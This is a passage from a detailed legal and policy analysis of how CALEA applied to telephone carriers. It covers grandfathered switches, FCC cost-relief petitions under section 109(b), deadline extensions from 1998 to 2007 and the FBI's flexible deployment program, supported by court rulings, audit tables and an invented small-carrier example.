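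It is unclear whether the FBI ever made the 2001 definitions final. It accepted comments on them until December 4, 2001, and they are best read as the FBI's view of the law, not a binding rule. Even a final definition would not have settled every case, because the courts would have the last word in an enforcement proceeding, as the FBI conceded in 1998.

### A 1993 switch in three cases

The table applies the two proposals to a switch that a carrier put into service in 1993 and changed later, and shows how the answer varies with the date of the change.

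| Change to the 1993 switch | 1998 proposal | 2001 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| New software in 1997 | Stays grandfathered, unless the change is fundamental or substantial and impedes wiretaps | Stays grandfathered |
| The same software in March 1999 | Loses its status if the software impedes wiretaps at all | Stays grandfathered |
| The same software in 2000 | Loses its status if the software impedes wiretaps at all | Loses its status if the software hampers wiretaps and the carrier does not fix the problem in time |
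| More lines, in any year | Stays grandfathered if the addition does not impede wiretaps | Stays grandfathered |
| Move to another site in 1997, with a different switch taking its place | No definition of "replaced" | Stays grandfathered |
| The same move in 2000 | No definition of "replaced" | Loses its status |

**New software.** The 1997 software change is easy to judge under the 2001 proposal, because the carrier made it before compliant technology should have been available. For changes made from 2000 on, it matters what the software did. In one of the FBI's examples, a general software upgrade on January 2, 2000 made the network more efficient and existing services easier to use. The switch kept its status because the upgrade added no obstacle to wiretaps. Activating a dormant call-forwarding feature, however, could count as a significant upgrade.

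The FBI's test was whether a change to an old switch made surveillance harder than before. A switch that had never been able to deliver call-identifying information therefore kept its grandfathered status when the carrier installed software that left this defect unchanged. A carrier could improve an old switch for years without ever having to make it compliant.

In the FBI's example, a carrier adds hardware and software so that an old switch can handle more calls. The switch keeps its status because the definition concerns the four capabilities, not the number of customers. Under the rejected 20 percent test, a switch could have lost its status after a large expansion, even though the police would have been no worse off.

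If the carrier instead adds customers by installing a second switch beside the first, the old switch remains grandfathered, but the carrier must make the new one compliant at its own expense, even if the two are identical and share the same calls. A carrier that wanted to avoid CALEA costs therefore had a reason to extend old switches before buying new ones.

In two of the FBI's examples, a carrier installs another switch in place of an old one and reinstalls the old one at a different office. The examples differ only in the date. The old switch keeps its status if the swap happens on January 2, 1995, but loses it if the swap happens on January 2, 2000, even though it is just as useful to the police. The FBI treated the later swap as a replacement because the carrier could by then have bought compliant equipment.

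In 2000, whether an old switch kept its status also depended on whether the carrier replaced it. In another example, a carrier removes an old "blue type" switch, leaves its place empty, and uses the switch to replace an old "green type" switch elsewhere. The blue switch keeps its status, and the green one loses it.

If one carrier sold part of its network to another and the old switches stayed where they were, they remained grandfathered. If the buyer moved an old switch into its own network, the switch counted as new under the FBI's reading of "installed or deployed", because it had not been operating in the buyer's network on the cutoff date. This applied even to a sale on January 2, 1995.

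The 2001 definitions are clear enough to settle each case, but the statute's wording alone is not. The definitions would also have required carriers to keep records of when they moved each switch and what replaced it, although the FBI thought ordinary business records would be enough.

### The parallel rule for capacity

Payment for capacity depended on whether the carrier had listed the system in the statement of shortfalls it owed the FBI within 180 days of the capacity notice. The 1995 cutoff did not affect this payment.

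The FBI published its notice on March 12, 1998, so carriers' statements were due around September of that year. The two rules could therefore have different results for a switch installed in 1996. The carrier had to pay for the switch's wiretap capability because it was installed after January 1, 1995. But if the switch had too few ports to meet the FBI's estimate and the carrier listed it in its 1998 statement, the carrier did not have to add ports until the FBI agreed to pay for them.

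USTA and the FBI disagreed about who should pay for capacity that carriers added after submitting their statements. USTA argued that the government had to pay for its share of any new capacity it used. The FBI said it owed money only for modifications that a carrier had listed and the FBI had agreed to fund. USTA warned that, under the FBI's position, a carrier that expected to grow would build only enough for its customers, then wait for the next FBI notice and ask the government to pay for the shortfall.

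On January 18, 2002, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FBI on payment. Judge Williams reasoned that section 104(e) compensates carriers only for "modifications" to systems that already existed when the carrier filed its statement. If a carrier later built spare capacity for its own reasons, the government could use it without paying. USTA pointed out that CALEA bars a court from ordering a carrier to supply more capacity than the government has agreed to reimburse. Judge Williams answered that this provision, read literally, would also cover capacity that existed before the FBI's first notice, which even USTA did not claim. He did not dispute that the FBI's reading might distort carriers' incentives, but he thought the text settled the question.

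USTA had also argued that the court should not defer to the FBI's interpretation because the FBI had a financial interest in the outcome, but the court did not decide this point. The same concern applied to the FBI's definitions of "installed or deployed" and "significantly upgraded", because classifying less equipment as old meant fewer claims on the compliance fund.

The FBI lost the rest of the case, which concerned how it had calculated and expressed its capacity needs:

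- It had given carriers five business days to expand from the number of intercepts expected at first to the maximum. Its only justification was the time that carriers usually took to set up a single wiretap. Carriers would have to order, install and test new hardware, so the court struck down the five-day rule.
- It had counted all types of surveillance alike. Intercepting the content of calls might need up to five delivery channels, while a pen register typically needed one.
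- It had counted two intercepts as simultaneous if they occurred on the same day, even if they lasted only moments and never overlapped.

The court left the two counting methods in force but sent them back for a better explanation. The FBI responded nearly two years later, in the Federal Register (2003). It defended the same-day count by arguing that CALEA refers to the number of intercepts agencies "may" conduct at once, and that two people under surveillance on the same day may both be on the phone at the same time. It also noted that a pen register is in use for as long as it is installed, and that some intercept equipment is occupied for the whole length of a court order, whether or not the target is talking. To separate the types of surveillance, it offered carriers a method of dividing its existing totals between call content and call-identifying information.

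### Old and new switches in the 2006 audit

Grandfathering gave carriers a reason to wait, so old switches should have lagged behind new ones. The five wireline carriers that gave the DOJ Office of the Inspector General figures for its 2006 audit counted the two groups separately, and the auditors reported the answers without naming the companies:

| Carrier | Pre-1995 switches | Compliant | Post-1995 switches | Compliant |
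|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireline A | 1,900 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Wireline B | 634 | 634 | 113 | 113 |
| Wireline C | Unknown | Unknown | 270 | 270 |
| Wireline D | 1,311 | 989 | 380 | 380 |
| Wireline E | 290 | 1 | 222 | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) | 1,285 | 1,285 (100%) |

Wireline A had made all 300 of its newer switches compliant and none of its 1,900 older ones. Wireline E had made all 222 of its newer switches compliant and one of its 290 older ones. Both companies had employees who could do the work but, like Wireline D, were awaiting payment for the rest. Wireline B and Wireline D had together made 1,623 older switches compliant, so age alone did not prevent compliance.

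The 39 percent figure depends heavily on one company. Wireline A owned 1,900 of the 2,511 older switches that did not comply, and without it the compliance rate for older switches would have been 73 percent. Wireline C had inherited many of its 270 switches from other carriers and did not know how many dated from before 1995. If all of them did, the rate for older switches would have been 43 percent. A gap would remain in either case, but its size is uncertain.

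The table also cannot separate the effects of money and legal duty. Until the government agreed to pay, the law required carriers to modify only their newer switches. Carriers might have modified their older switches without reimbursement if the law had required it, as they did with the newer ones. The type of equipment could also have mattered, since some older models may have needed more work or extra hardware, and the auditors did not compare costs by model.

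The word "compliant" may also have caused some confusion, since it could describe a switch that lacked the capability but was deemed compliant. Wirelines A, D and E evidently used it only for switches that had the capability, since they counted switches awaiting payment as noncompliant. Wireline B, which reported that all its switches were compliant, most likely used it the same way.

The national figures in the 2004 audit suggest a smaller gap between newer and older equipment, with CALEA software on about half of newer wireline switches and about two-fifths of older ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the five carriers' answers because they are from an earlier date and measure whether the software was loaded, not whether it was activated. They still make it unlikely that every newer switch in the country complied, and they suggest that the duty to pay for newer equipment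 did not by itself produce quick results.

The FBI gave up on further activation agreements in 2007. If a carrier had requested payment for a switch but had not reached an agreement, the switch could then remain deemed compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it, which the carrier would do on its own schedule.

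## When cost excused a carrier: "reasonably achievable"

Carriers had to pay for modifying equipment installed after the 1995 cutoff unless the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". Congress used this phrase in three sections of the Act, with a different meaning in each.

### Time, cost and enforcement

| Provision | Who decides | Question | Result if compliance is not reasonably achievable |
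|---|---|---|---|
| Section 107(c) | FCC | Can the carrier comply using technology available before the deadline? | The carrier can get more time |
| Section 109(b) | FCC | Would compliance impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its users? | The carrier can ask the Attorney General to pay |
| Section 108 | Federal court | Can the carrier comply using available technology, or could it have done so by acting in time? | The court cannot order compliance |

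A carrier had a case for more time, however rich it was, if its manufacturer had not finished the CALEA software by October 1998. It had a case for cost relief if the software was on sale but buying it would have meant doubling the carrier's prices. A carrier that had ignored the Act for five years could not defend itself in court by showing that it was unable to comply within a week, because the court would also consider what it could have done earlier.

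Under section 108, a court may not order a carrier to comply if the FCC has already excused it under section 109(b), unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay. A court that does order compliance must set a reasonable time for it, considering the carrier's good faith, its share of the blame for any delay, and the effect on its ability to stay in business.

Congress used a similar phrase, "reasonably available", to limit the call-identifying information that carriers must deliver. The Justice Department objected to considering cost in deciding what was reasonably available. It feared that the FCC would excuse a whole class of carriers when only one or two had a good case. Section 109(b) avoids this problem because the FCC judges particular equipment, but each carrier must prove its own case.

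### How a carrier asked for relief

The procedure in section 109(b) has four steps:

1. A carrier or any other interested person petitions the FCC about equipment installed or deployed after January 1, 1995. Manufacturers and their associations may also petition.
2. The FCC notifies the Attorney General and has one year to rule.
3. If the FCC finds that compliance is reasonably achievable, the carrier must pay for it. If not, the carrier may apply to the Attorney General for payment.
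4. The Attorney General may agree to pay if Congress has appropriated the money. If he declines, the law deems the carrier compliant.

The payment could be smaller than the one for grandfathered equipment, because the Attorney General may cover only "the additional reasonable costs" of making compliance reasonably achievable. On the most natural reading, the carrier still pays whatever share it can reasonably afford.

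A successful petition therefore did not guarantee payment, but it protected the carrier from bearing the excessive cost. The compliance fund was nearly empty by the end of 2007, so any relief the FCC granted after that would have excused the carrier altogether unless Congress provided more money. In practice, the FCC would have been deciding whether police should go without the capability on that equipment.

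The FCC concluded in 2006 that this protection ends when the carrier replaces the equipment, significantly upgrades it, or otherwise makes a major modification to it. Congress wrote that limit into the rule for grandfathered equipment but not into section 109(b). The FCC's reading is easy to defend for replacements, since a ruling about one switch does not cover the switch that replaces it, but it has less support in the text for upgrades.

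Filing a petition did not suspend the deadline, so a carrier that filed on the last day could be out of compliance for up to a year while it waited for an answer.

### The eleven factors

Section 109(b) requires the FCC to consider eleven factors, labeled A to K. They fall into five groups:

- **Security and privacy:** the effect on public safety and national security (A), and the need to protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept (C).
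- **Cost and ability to pay:** the effect on rates for basic residential telephone service (B), the need to meet the requirements by cost-effective methods (D), and the carrier's financial resources (H).
- **The equipment:** the effect on its nature and cost (E), the effect on its operation (F), and how far its design and development began before January 1, 1995 (J).
- **The market:** the policy of encouraging new technologies and services (G), and the effect on competition (I).
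- **Anything else** the FCC considers appropriate (K).

Congress did not say how much weight each factor should have or set a price above which compliance becomes unreasonable. The FCC tried to fill some of these gaps in an August 1999 policy statement, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. It declined to give any factor special weight in advance, but said it would consider public safety in every case and expected privacy and innovation to matter in many.

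When assessing cost, the FCC would count only what the carrier would not have spent "but for" CALEA. A carrier could include extra overhead that resulted from CALEA, but not general upgrades or ordinary overhead. Timing therefore affected the cost. If a carrier added the capability during a routine upgrade, the additional cost would be low and the FCC would generally expect the carrier to bear it. If law enforcement opposed an extension and the carrier had to do the work early at substantial extra cost, the FCC might find that compliance was not reasonably achievable. So the FBI could weaken a carrier's case for cost relief by supporting its request for more time.

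The FCC generally did not expect a carrier to change vendors to buy costly new switches, or to replace costly existing facilities. Carriers had warned that CALEA would raise rates, lower quality and keep services off the market, but the FCC called these arguments speculative and wanted detailed figures from each petitioner.

A carrier could also cite late standards or a lack of compliant products if it used specific facts to show that these had made compliance infeasible for its equipment. The FCC did not expect many small rural carriers to need cost relief if law enforcement and the industry agreed on a flexible schedule for areas with few wiretaps. More generally, it thought that with extensions of time, section 109(b) might be needed only in "unusual cases".

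### The proof that the FCC demanded in 2006

The FCC extended CALEA to broadband and internet telephone providers, which had until May 14, 2007 to comply. In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), the FCC concluded that it could no longer grant extensions for equipment deployed on or after October 25, 1998. That left Section 109(b) as the only relief for most new services, and the FCC described it as a way of recovering costs in "extraordinary cases".

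A petitioner now had to examine every possible way of complying and show that each would impose significant difficulty or expense. The options included upgrades, retrofits, equipment shared with other companies, and trusted third parties (firms that run intercepts for carriers). The FCC would probably dismiss a petition that omitted an option the agency knew about. The carrier's preferred solution did not matter if a cheaper one was reasonable, and the Justice Department could choose which solution to pay for.

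An FCC web page about these petitions describes the carrier's burden as proving that "at least one particular solution" is not reasonably achievable, but the order requires that proof for all solutions. A carrier that relied on the web page could have prepared too weak a case.

The FCC also required carriers to document sustained negotiations with manufacturers and third parties, and required broadband providers to show what they had done throughout the 18-month transition. It expected that few petitions, if any, could succeed before the transition ended.

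A carrier could not get relief just by showing that the industry had no standard or that no manufacturer sold a solution. The FCC had to decide whether compliance would impose significant difficulty or expense. To do that, it needed a specific solution whose cost it could examine, so the carrier had to propose its own and show why it could not afford it. CALEA also requires carriers to comply even without a standard, so excusing them automatically would have contradicted the Act and made it easier for them to wait for someone else to solve the problem.

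Commenters pointed out that small carriers had neither the money nor the bargaining power to develop solutions. The FCC conceded that a small rural carrier might be able to offer just one genuine solution if it showed that it lacked the resources to investigate more.

The FCC now gave greater weight to national security and public safety, which it had declined to do in 1999. For the other factors it described the evidence it expected:

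- **Demand for wiretaps:** the number of surveillance requests the carrier had received over the previous five years.
- **Financial resources:** current balance sheets and an analysis of available debt and equity. Small rural carriers also had to cover state and federal loan and assistance programs.
- **Innovation:** a specific technology or service that CALEA was keeping off the market.
- **Competition:** a specific and quantifiable harm.
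- **Privacy:** persuasive evidence that the available solutions, including those of third parties, could not protect customers' communications.

Each petition cost $5,200 to file. Small carriers asked to file jointly to save money, but the FCC refused because carriers' equipment and finances differ.

### A small carrier's petition

In this invented example, a rural telephone company in 2007 has 4,000 subscribers, a profit of $150,000 a year, and one switch, which it installed in 1999. The switch comes from a small manufacturer that never sold the FBI a license. The manufacturer quotes $100,000 for CALEA software and installation, including $25,000 for a general software release the company already planned to buy.

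The company can count only $75,000 as additional cost, or $18.75 per subscriber. If a larger carrier paid the same price for a switch serving 50,000 subscribers, its cost would be $1.50 per subscriber. A fixed software price is much harder on a small carrier, which is the best argument in the company's petition.

**Cost-effective methods.** The company must also look for alternatives. A trusted third party offers to run its intercepts for $15,000 a year. The FCC recommended comparing such options by present value, which is what future payments are worth today. At a discount rate of 8 percent, five years of the fees are worth about $60,000. This is less than the software would cost, so the FCC would judge the petition against that figure.

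**Rates and financial resources.** The third party's fee is about 31 cents per subscriber per month, or a tenth of the company's profit. The company would have to show that it could not absorb the fee, recover it through rates, or borrow the money.

**Public safety.** The company has received no wiretap orders in five years, which helps its case. But the police could argue that a future investigation may depend on a wiretap at this switch, and the FCC gives public safety extra weight.

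The FCC would probably deny this petition. If the company paid lawyers and accountants $20,000 to prepare it, the petition would cost $25,200 with the filing fee, which is more than a year and a half of the third party's service would cost.

The result could change if no third party could serve the switch and the company could comply only by replacing it for $600,000. That would cost $150 per subscriber and four years' profit, and under the 1999 guidance the FCC would generally not consider compliance reasonably achievable. If the company could reasonably afford $60,000, it could ask the Attorney General for the other $540,000, but he would have little reason to spend that much on a switch with no record of wiretaps. If he declined, the company would be deemed compliant and could keep the switch.

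### Cost-effective methods in the technical standard

CALEA also required the FCC to consider cost when it set technical standards for the whole industry. Under section 107(b), if the FCC changes a deficient industry standard, the new standard must meet the Act's requirements "by cost-effective methods" and minimize the cost to residential ratepayers.

The first test was the punch list, the nine capabilities that the FBI wanted added to the J-Standard, the industry's interim standard of December 1997. In August 1999 the FCC added six of them. Five manufacturers had estimated their likely revenue at $916 million for the J-Standard and $414 million for the punch list. In the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999), the agency gave the cost of each item it adopted as a percentage of both totals. The dollar amounts below apply the punch-list percentages to the $414 million:

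| Capability | Share of J-Standard cost | Share of punch-list cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls that the target sets up | 4% | 9% | $37 million |
| Who is on hold, joins or leaves a conference call | 7% | 15% | $62 million |
| The target's use of features such as call forwarding | 4% | 8% | $33 million |
| Network signals such as ringing and busy tones | 6% | 14% | $58 million |
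| Timing information to match call data with content | 2% | 5% | $21 million |
| Digits dialed after a call connects | 13% | 29% | $120 million |
| Total | 36% | 80% | $331 million |

The FCC acknowledged that the manufacturers' figures did not include all of the carriers' costs. Some estimates for the J-Standard alone ran as high as $4 billion.

In the D.C. Circuit, industry and privacy groups challenged four of the six items: the conference-call signals, the use of features, the network signals and the dialed digits. On August 15, 2000, Judge Tatel set all four aside, partly because the FCC had not shown that they were cost-effective. The FCC had compared each item's cost with the J-Standard's and found it "not so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion". But it had not compared that cost with the cost of getting the same information another way, explained how it measured cost-effectiveness,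 or estimated the effect on residential rates.

Judge Tatel noted that the punch list raised the cost of the J-Standard by more than 45 percent, and asked whether 90 percent would have been too much. The FCC's lawyer had replied at oral argument, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise." The 45 percent appears to cover all nine items the FBI requested, since by the FCC's own percentages, the six it adopted added about 36 percent. The court's criticism applies to either figure, because the FCC had justified neither. The court called this "a classic case of arbitrary and capricious agency action", but it did not find the items too expensive, so the FCC could adopt them again with a better explanation.

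In its April 2002 *Order on Remand*, the FCC interpreted "cost-effective" mainly as a comparison, in which the cheapest way to achieve a required result is the cost-effective one. WorldCom, a long-distance carrier, had argued that a capability could be too costly even if there was no alternative. The Justice Department and the FBI answered that the FCC's task was to avoid unnecessary expense, not to decide whether a capability was worth its price. The FCC decided that it would consider the burden on carriers even without an alternative to compare, but would not reject a capability on a cost-benefit test, because Congress had already weighed costs and benefits when it chose the requirements.

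The FCC then restored all four items and gave carriers until June 30, 2002 to provide them. It found the burden acceptable for several reasons. The FBI had paid for the software on more than 90 percent of switches, and most carriers could install it during routine upgrades. The manufacturers had put all six items into one package, so removing some might save nothing. Grandfathered equipment was protected, and carriers could recover some costs through wiretap fees.

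These were good reasons to think that carriers could afford the punch list, but weaker evidence that it was a cost-effective method. The FBI's licenses moved the cost from carriers to taxpayers without reducing it. The manufacturers' package made the items look cheap partly because the FCC had already ordered all six in 1999.

The FCC directed carriers with unusually high costs to section 109(b), which it called the "ultimate check on cost considerations". When the cellular industry's trade association complained that the FBI's licenses would not cover all carriers equally, the FCC referred the less-covered carriers to the same provision. Some of them did have trouble getting the software. In April 2001 the telephone industry reported that Ericsson had not set a release date for punch-list software on one of its switches, and it was not known whether another manufacturer, Mitel, would offer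 the capabilities at all.

### Why few carriers seem to have used the test

Carriers appear to have rarely petitioned for cost relief. When the FCC outlined its 2006 order, it planned to settle pending petitions for more time but mentioned none about cost. Its discussion of the eleven factors in the Federal Register cites no petition that it had already decided. The exact number is hard to establish because the filings contain financial data and reveal which networks the police cannot tap, so the FCC treats them as confidential. A later grant could also have attracted little public notice.

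One explanation is that most carriers could afford to comply. The FBI's licenses had removed the largest software cost, and the five wireline carriers in the 2006 audit by the Justice Department's Inspector General had made all of their newer switches compliant. BellSouth had told the FCC that the six punch-list items would cost it between $193 million and $286 million, depending partly on how many manufacturers sold licenses to the FBI. The Justice Department and the FBI called this estimate unsubstantiated. BellSouth's later activation agreement was for $1.6 million. It covered different work, and the FBI had bought the software in the meantime, but the gap between the two figures suggests that BellSouth's original estimate was a poor guide to what it would need.

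Another explanation is that carriers had easier ways to avoid the cost. Until 2006, a carrier could request an extension with far less proof, often with the FBI's support. A carrier in an area with few wiretaps could also do nothing, since it did not have to report whether it complied. A carrier that petitioned would have revealed its noncompliance to the FCC and the Attorney General, and would have had no protection while it waited for a ruling.

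The FBI's low estimate of activation on wireline switches does not settle the question, because it includes grandfathered switches, for which section 109(b) was not available, and switches whose owners had more time. The evidence that large carriers could afford to comply is fairly strong because it comes from their own compliance and the prices they accepted. For small carriers whose switches the licenses did not cover, the shortage of petitions is very weak evidence, since preparing one could cost much of what they hoped to save.

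## Deadlines and extensions, 1998 to 2007

Carriers had little need for cost relief while they could get deadline extensions. Section 107(c) lets the FCC extend the deadline when a carrier cannot comply using available technology. Each extension can last only as long as the carrier needs, up to two years from the date the FCC grants it, but the carrier can petition again. By March 2006 the FCC had granted hundreds of extensions, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, but had never granted relief under section 109(b), the cost provision.

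### The deadlines

Most of the deadlines applied to circuit-mode calls, in which the network holds a path open for the length of the call, as traditional telephone switches did. The FCC set separate deadlines for packet-mode communications, which a network splits into small units and routes separately, as the internet does.

| What the deadline covered | Original date | New date | Legal basis | Stated reason |
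|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four capabilities, for all carriers | October 25, 1998 | June 30, 2000 | Section 107(c), one extension for the whole industry | No available technology would let any carrier comply |
| Capacity | October 25, 1998, or three years after the FBI's notice if later | March 12, 2001 | Section 104 | The FBI published its notice on March 12, 1998 |
| The four capabilities, for carriers that petitioned | June 30, 2000 | June 30, 2002 | Section 107(c), with FBI support | These carriers could not comply with the available technology |
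| Packet-mode communications | September 30, 2001 | November 19, 2001 | Section 107(b) for the original date, and an FCC public notice for the new one | The FCC chose the original date to give manufacturers time to develop the capability |
| Packet-mode communications, for carriers in the FBI's program | November 19, 2001 | November 19, 2003 (proposed) | Section 107(c) | The FBI canceled this round because there were too few technical standards |
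| The six punch-list items | September 30, 2001 | June 30, 2002 | Section 107(b) | The D.C. Circuit set aside four items in 2000, and the FCC restored them in April 2002 |
| Circuit-mode equipment that was still unfinished | June 30, 2002 | June 30, 2004 | Section 107(c) | Carriers said that the available technology did not yet work in their networks |
| Circuit-mode equipment that was still unfinished | June 30, 2004 | June 30, 2006 (requested) | Section 107(c) | As above, but the FCC had not ruled on these petitions by March 2006 |
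| Broadband access and internet telephony | May 14, 2007 | No change | The FCC's 2005 ruling that CALEA covers these services | The FCC wanted one firm date for all providers |

A carrier that petitioned for every extension could have delayed compliance for a switch it had installed in 1996 until June 30, 2006, almost twelve years after Congress passed the Act. The table mostly omits grandfathered switches because in practice they had no deadline until the government agreed to pay for modifying them.

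### The blanket extension of 1998

On March 30, 1998, AT&T Wireless and two manufacturers, Lucent and Ericsson, asked the FCC for two more years. About twenty other petitions followed. Every carrier that commented said no compliant equipment would be available by October 25.

The manufacturers agreed, for somewhat different reasons. Lucent and Ericsson, which had been building equipment to the J-Standard, told the FCC that further work would waste money while the FBI and privacy groups were still trying to change the standard. Nortel blamed the FBI's late notice about capacity. Bell Emergis, which was developing a system that worked largely outside the switch, was closest to finishing but also expected serious difficulties meeting the date.

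The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, adopted on September 10, 1998, extended the deadline for the whole industry to June 30, 2000. The FBI had opposed the extension.

The FBI argued that the carriers were really complaining about the lack of a settled standard, which CALEA does not accept as an excuse. The FCC agreed with the FBI about the law but said it was granting the extension because nobody would be selling equipment that met the existing standard, or any alternative, by October. That reasoning is sound under section 107(c), which makes extensions depend only on whether technology is available. It is less convincing as an account of what had happened, since Lucent and Ericsson had told the FCC that they were holding back because of the dispute over the standard.

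The FBI also warned that a delay would make it harder to protect the public from crime. Carriers replied that they already helped with wiretaps and would keep doing so. The FCC accepted this and added that the extension would not delay anything, because the equipment would not exist in October either way.

The FBI's alternative was a set of forbearance agreements. Under these, it would promise not to sue a manufacturer and its customers, and they would promise to develop and use equipment that met CALEA's requirements. The FCC found several faults with this plan:

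- State and local police would not be bound by the FBI's promise and could still take a carrier to court.
- The FBI would in effect be able to extend the deadline at will, although Congress had given that power to the FCC.
- Carriers might have to commit themselves to the J-Standard, which Congress meant to be voluntary.
- The FBI would have to negotiate with each company separately, and some would probably never sign.

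The FBI's last objection was that section 107(c) refers to a petition by a single carrier, so the FCC could not extend the deadline for everyone at once. The FCC answered that, under a general rule for reading federal statutes, singular words include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. It added that the answer would be the same for every carrier, and that handling potentially thousands of identical petitions would leave it less time to settle the dispute over the standard.

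### How the FCC arrived at June 30, 2000

Many carriers asked for two years from the date the FCC settled the standard. Others asked for two years from October 25, 1998. The FCC could not grant either request because section 107(c) caps an extension at two years from the date of the order. That made the latest possible date September 10, 2000, about six weeks before the date the second group wanted.

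The FBI wanted any extension to end two years after the publication of the J-Standard, in December 1999. The FCC used the same starting point but added time for installation:

1. The industry had published the J-Standard in December 1997. The FBI wanted to add nine items to it and privacy groups wanted to remove two, but nobody disputed the rest, which the FCC called the core.
2. Manufacturers needed about two years to develop equipment once they had a standard, an estimate for which the FCC relied heavily on the FBI's expertise. Equipment should therefore be generally available by December 31, 1999.
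3. Carriers needed six months to buy, test and install it, which led to June 30, 2000.

The last step was the weakest. Two trade associations, the United States Telephone Association and the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), had asked for twelve months to install the equipment. The FCC replied that the largest carriers would need twelve months for all their switches, and that smaller carriers could finish sooner. This was true, but the FCC gave the largest carriers half that time. Twelve months would also have run to the end of 2000, past the two-year cap.

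The FBI had also asked the FCC to set milestones for carriers and to grant the extension only once, unless a carrier had new reasons of its own. The FCC declined, partly because CALEA allows more than one extension. It still called June 30, 2000, a "firm deadline" and expected that nobody would need more time.

All five commissioners supported an extension and differed only over a few months. Susan Ness and Michael Powell considered the date aggressive but achievable. They also liked that it would not compete with the industry's work on the Year 2000 problem, the risk that older computers would misread dates after 1999. Harold Furchtgott-Roth would have preferred the full two years and doubted that anyone could predict so precisely when carriers would be ready. He partly blamed those who "simultaneously demand haste and create uncertainty" by trying to change the standard while insisting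 on rapid compliance. This described the FBI's position fairly well, although the FBI believed the standard left out things the Act required.

### Flexible deployment

Carriers did not meet the firm deadline. In January 2000, five months before it, the FBI opened the first round of flexible deployment, its program of supporting extensions in return for installation schedules. The FBI's *Flexible Deployment Assistance Guide* (2001), written for the packet-mode round, describes a procedure much like that of the first round:

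1. The carrier sent the FBI a list of its switches and other equipment, with the area each one served, the dates of past and planned software upgrades, and the number of wiretaps, pen registers and trap and trace devices on each one in every year from 1997 to 2000.
2. The FBI compared the carrier's upgrade plans with law enforcement's priorities, which it based on past surveillance.
3. The FBI and the carrier tried to agree on a schedule that dealt with high-priority equipment first and left the rest for the carrier's normal upgrades.
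4. If they agreed, the FBI sent the FCC a letter of support, on condition that the carrier kept to the schedule.

Suppose a carrier planned to upgrade two switches in 18 months, a city switch on which police had run thirty wiretaps in four years and a rural switch on which they had run none. The FBI would probably have asked the carrier to install the CALEA software on the city switch early and let the rural one wait. The carrier could then install the software on the rural switch during the planned upgrade, which would cost much less than a separate installation.

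The program was voluntary, but the FBI would not support a carrier that did not send its schedule. The FCC had said it would give "significant weight" to an agreement between a carrier and the FBI, so a letter of support was useful.

By the summer of 2001, more than a thousand wireline carriers had petitioned the FCC for extensions. The FCC first gave them a provisional extension to September 30, 2001, based on a short list of basic information. In an order of August 14, 2001, it gave a large group of them final extensions to the dates in their FBI letters, and told carriers unsure of their dates to telephone the FBI. Three years earlier, the FCC had rejected forbearance agreements partly because they would let the FBI extend the deadline at will. Flexible deployment gave the FBI much of that influence, although the FCC still made the formal decision and its extensions also protected carriers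 from state and local police.

The FBI ran four rounds, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006:

| Round | Equipment | Period for applying | Extension sought until | Carriers | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Wireline and wireless | January to June 2000 | June 30, 2002 | 1,400 | 10,784 |
| II | Packet-mode | August to November 2001 | November 19, 2003 | Canceled | Canceled |
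| III | Wireline and wireless | May to June 2002 | June 30, 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| IV | Wireline and wireless | May to June 2004 | June 30, 2006 | 400 | 1,287 |

The number of switches fell by 88 percent between the first round and the last. Some of the decline must reflect finished work, since carriers were installing the software throughout this period. But the last figure is far below the number of switches that still could not run a CALEA wiretap. One wireline carrier told the auditors that it had 1,900 older switches awaiting payment, more than the total for the fourth round. It needed no extension for these switches because the law deemed them compliant. The table therefore shows how many switches carriers wanted more time for, and is a poor measure of how many could run a CALEA wiretap.

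Participants averaged about eight switches in the first round, twelve in the third and three in the fourth. Many small carriers had apparently dropped out by 2002, and most of the large ones by 2004. Small carriers may have finished sooner because they had fewer switches to modify. Some may also have stopped filing because they did not expect a wiretap order.

### Why the FBI supported extensions it complained about

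FBI officials told the auditors that carriers could delay CALEA by continually asking for more time. An industry representative answered that the FBI itself had proposed flexible deployment to the FCC, and that a plan involving hundreds of extensions had been "good enough at the time."

The industry's account fits the record of the first round, when the FBI had several reasons to agree to a delay. It expected deployment to be much cheaper if carriers installed the software during their normal upgrades, and it hoped to reduce the government's own bill as well. Some software was also not ready. When the program began, the FBI had licensed only Nortel's software, and it reached its agreement with Lucent only three months before the deadline. If it had insisted on that deadline, it would have been demanding that carriers install software it had not yet paid for.

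The program also gave the FBI information that it could not otherwise require, since carriers that wanted a letter of support had to list their equipment and past wiretaps. The FBI could then direct carriers to the places where police did the most surveillance. In return, it accepted delays on switches where it expected little surveillance, which was probably a good trade in 2000.

The FBI's complaint is more reasonable for the later rounds. It had expected carriers to finish on the schedules they had agreed to, but hundreds asked for two more years. In the third round it refused to support extensions for Verizon, BellSouth and SBC, three of the largest wireline companies, because they would not accommodate its high-priority needs.

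In its petition for an extension past June 30, 2002, SBC said that it had worked for more than a year to make Siemens's CALEA software suitable for its network and that important questions still needed testing. It expected the FBI to claim that there was no technical obstacle, based on a test at a small rural carrier with a very different network. It also argued that the FBI could not force it to accept the software, because CALEA bars the government from dictating a network's design. SBC had an interest in delay, but its technical point was plausible. The auditors noted that each combination of carrier and manufacturer needed its own CALEA solution, so a successful test at one company did not prove that the software would work at another.

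### The end of most extensions in 2006

The FCC based its May 2006 cutoff for extensions on the wording of section 107(c), which lets a carrier petition if it proposes to install or has installed equipment "prior to the effective date of section 103." That date was October 25, 1998.

The FCC inferred that Congress had given carriers a limited period to modify existing networks and expected them to plan for CALEA in anything they installed later. A carrier that bought a switch in 1997 might need more time to retrofit it, but one that bought a switch in 2003 had known about the requirement for nine years and could have chosen equipment that met it.

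Some companies asked the FCC to grant extensions under the open-ended last factor in section 109(b), under a 1996 law that promotes advanced networks, or under its general authority to implement CALEA. The FCC doubted that Congress would write a specific limit into section 107(c) and also intend for the agency to avoid it by using a more general power.

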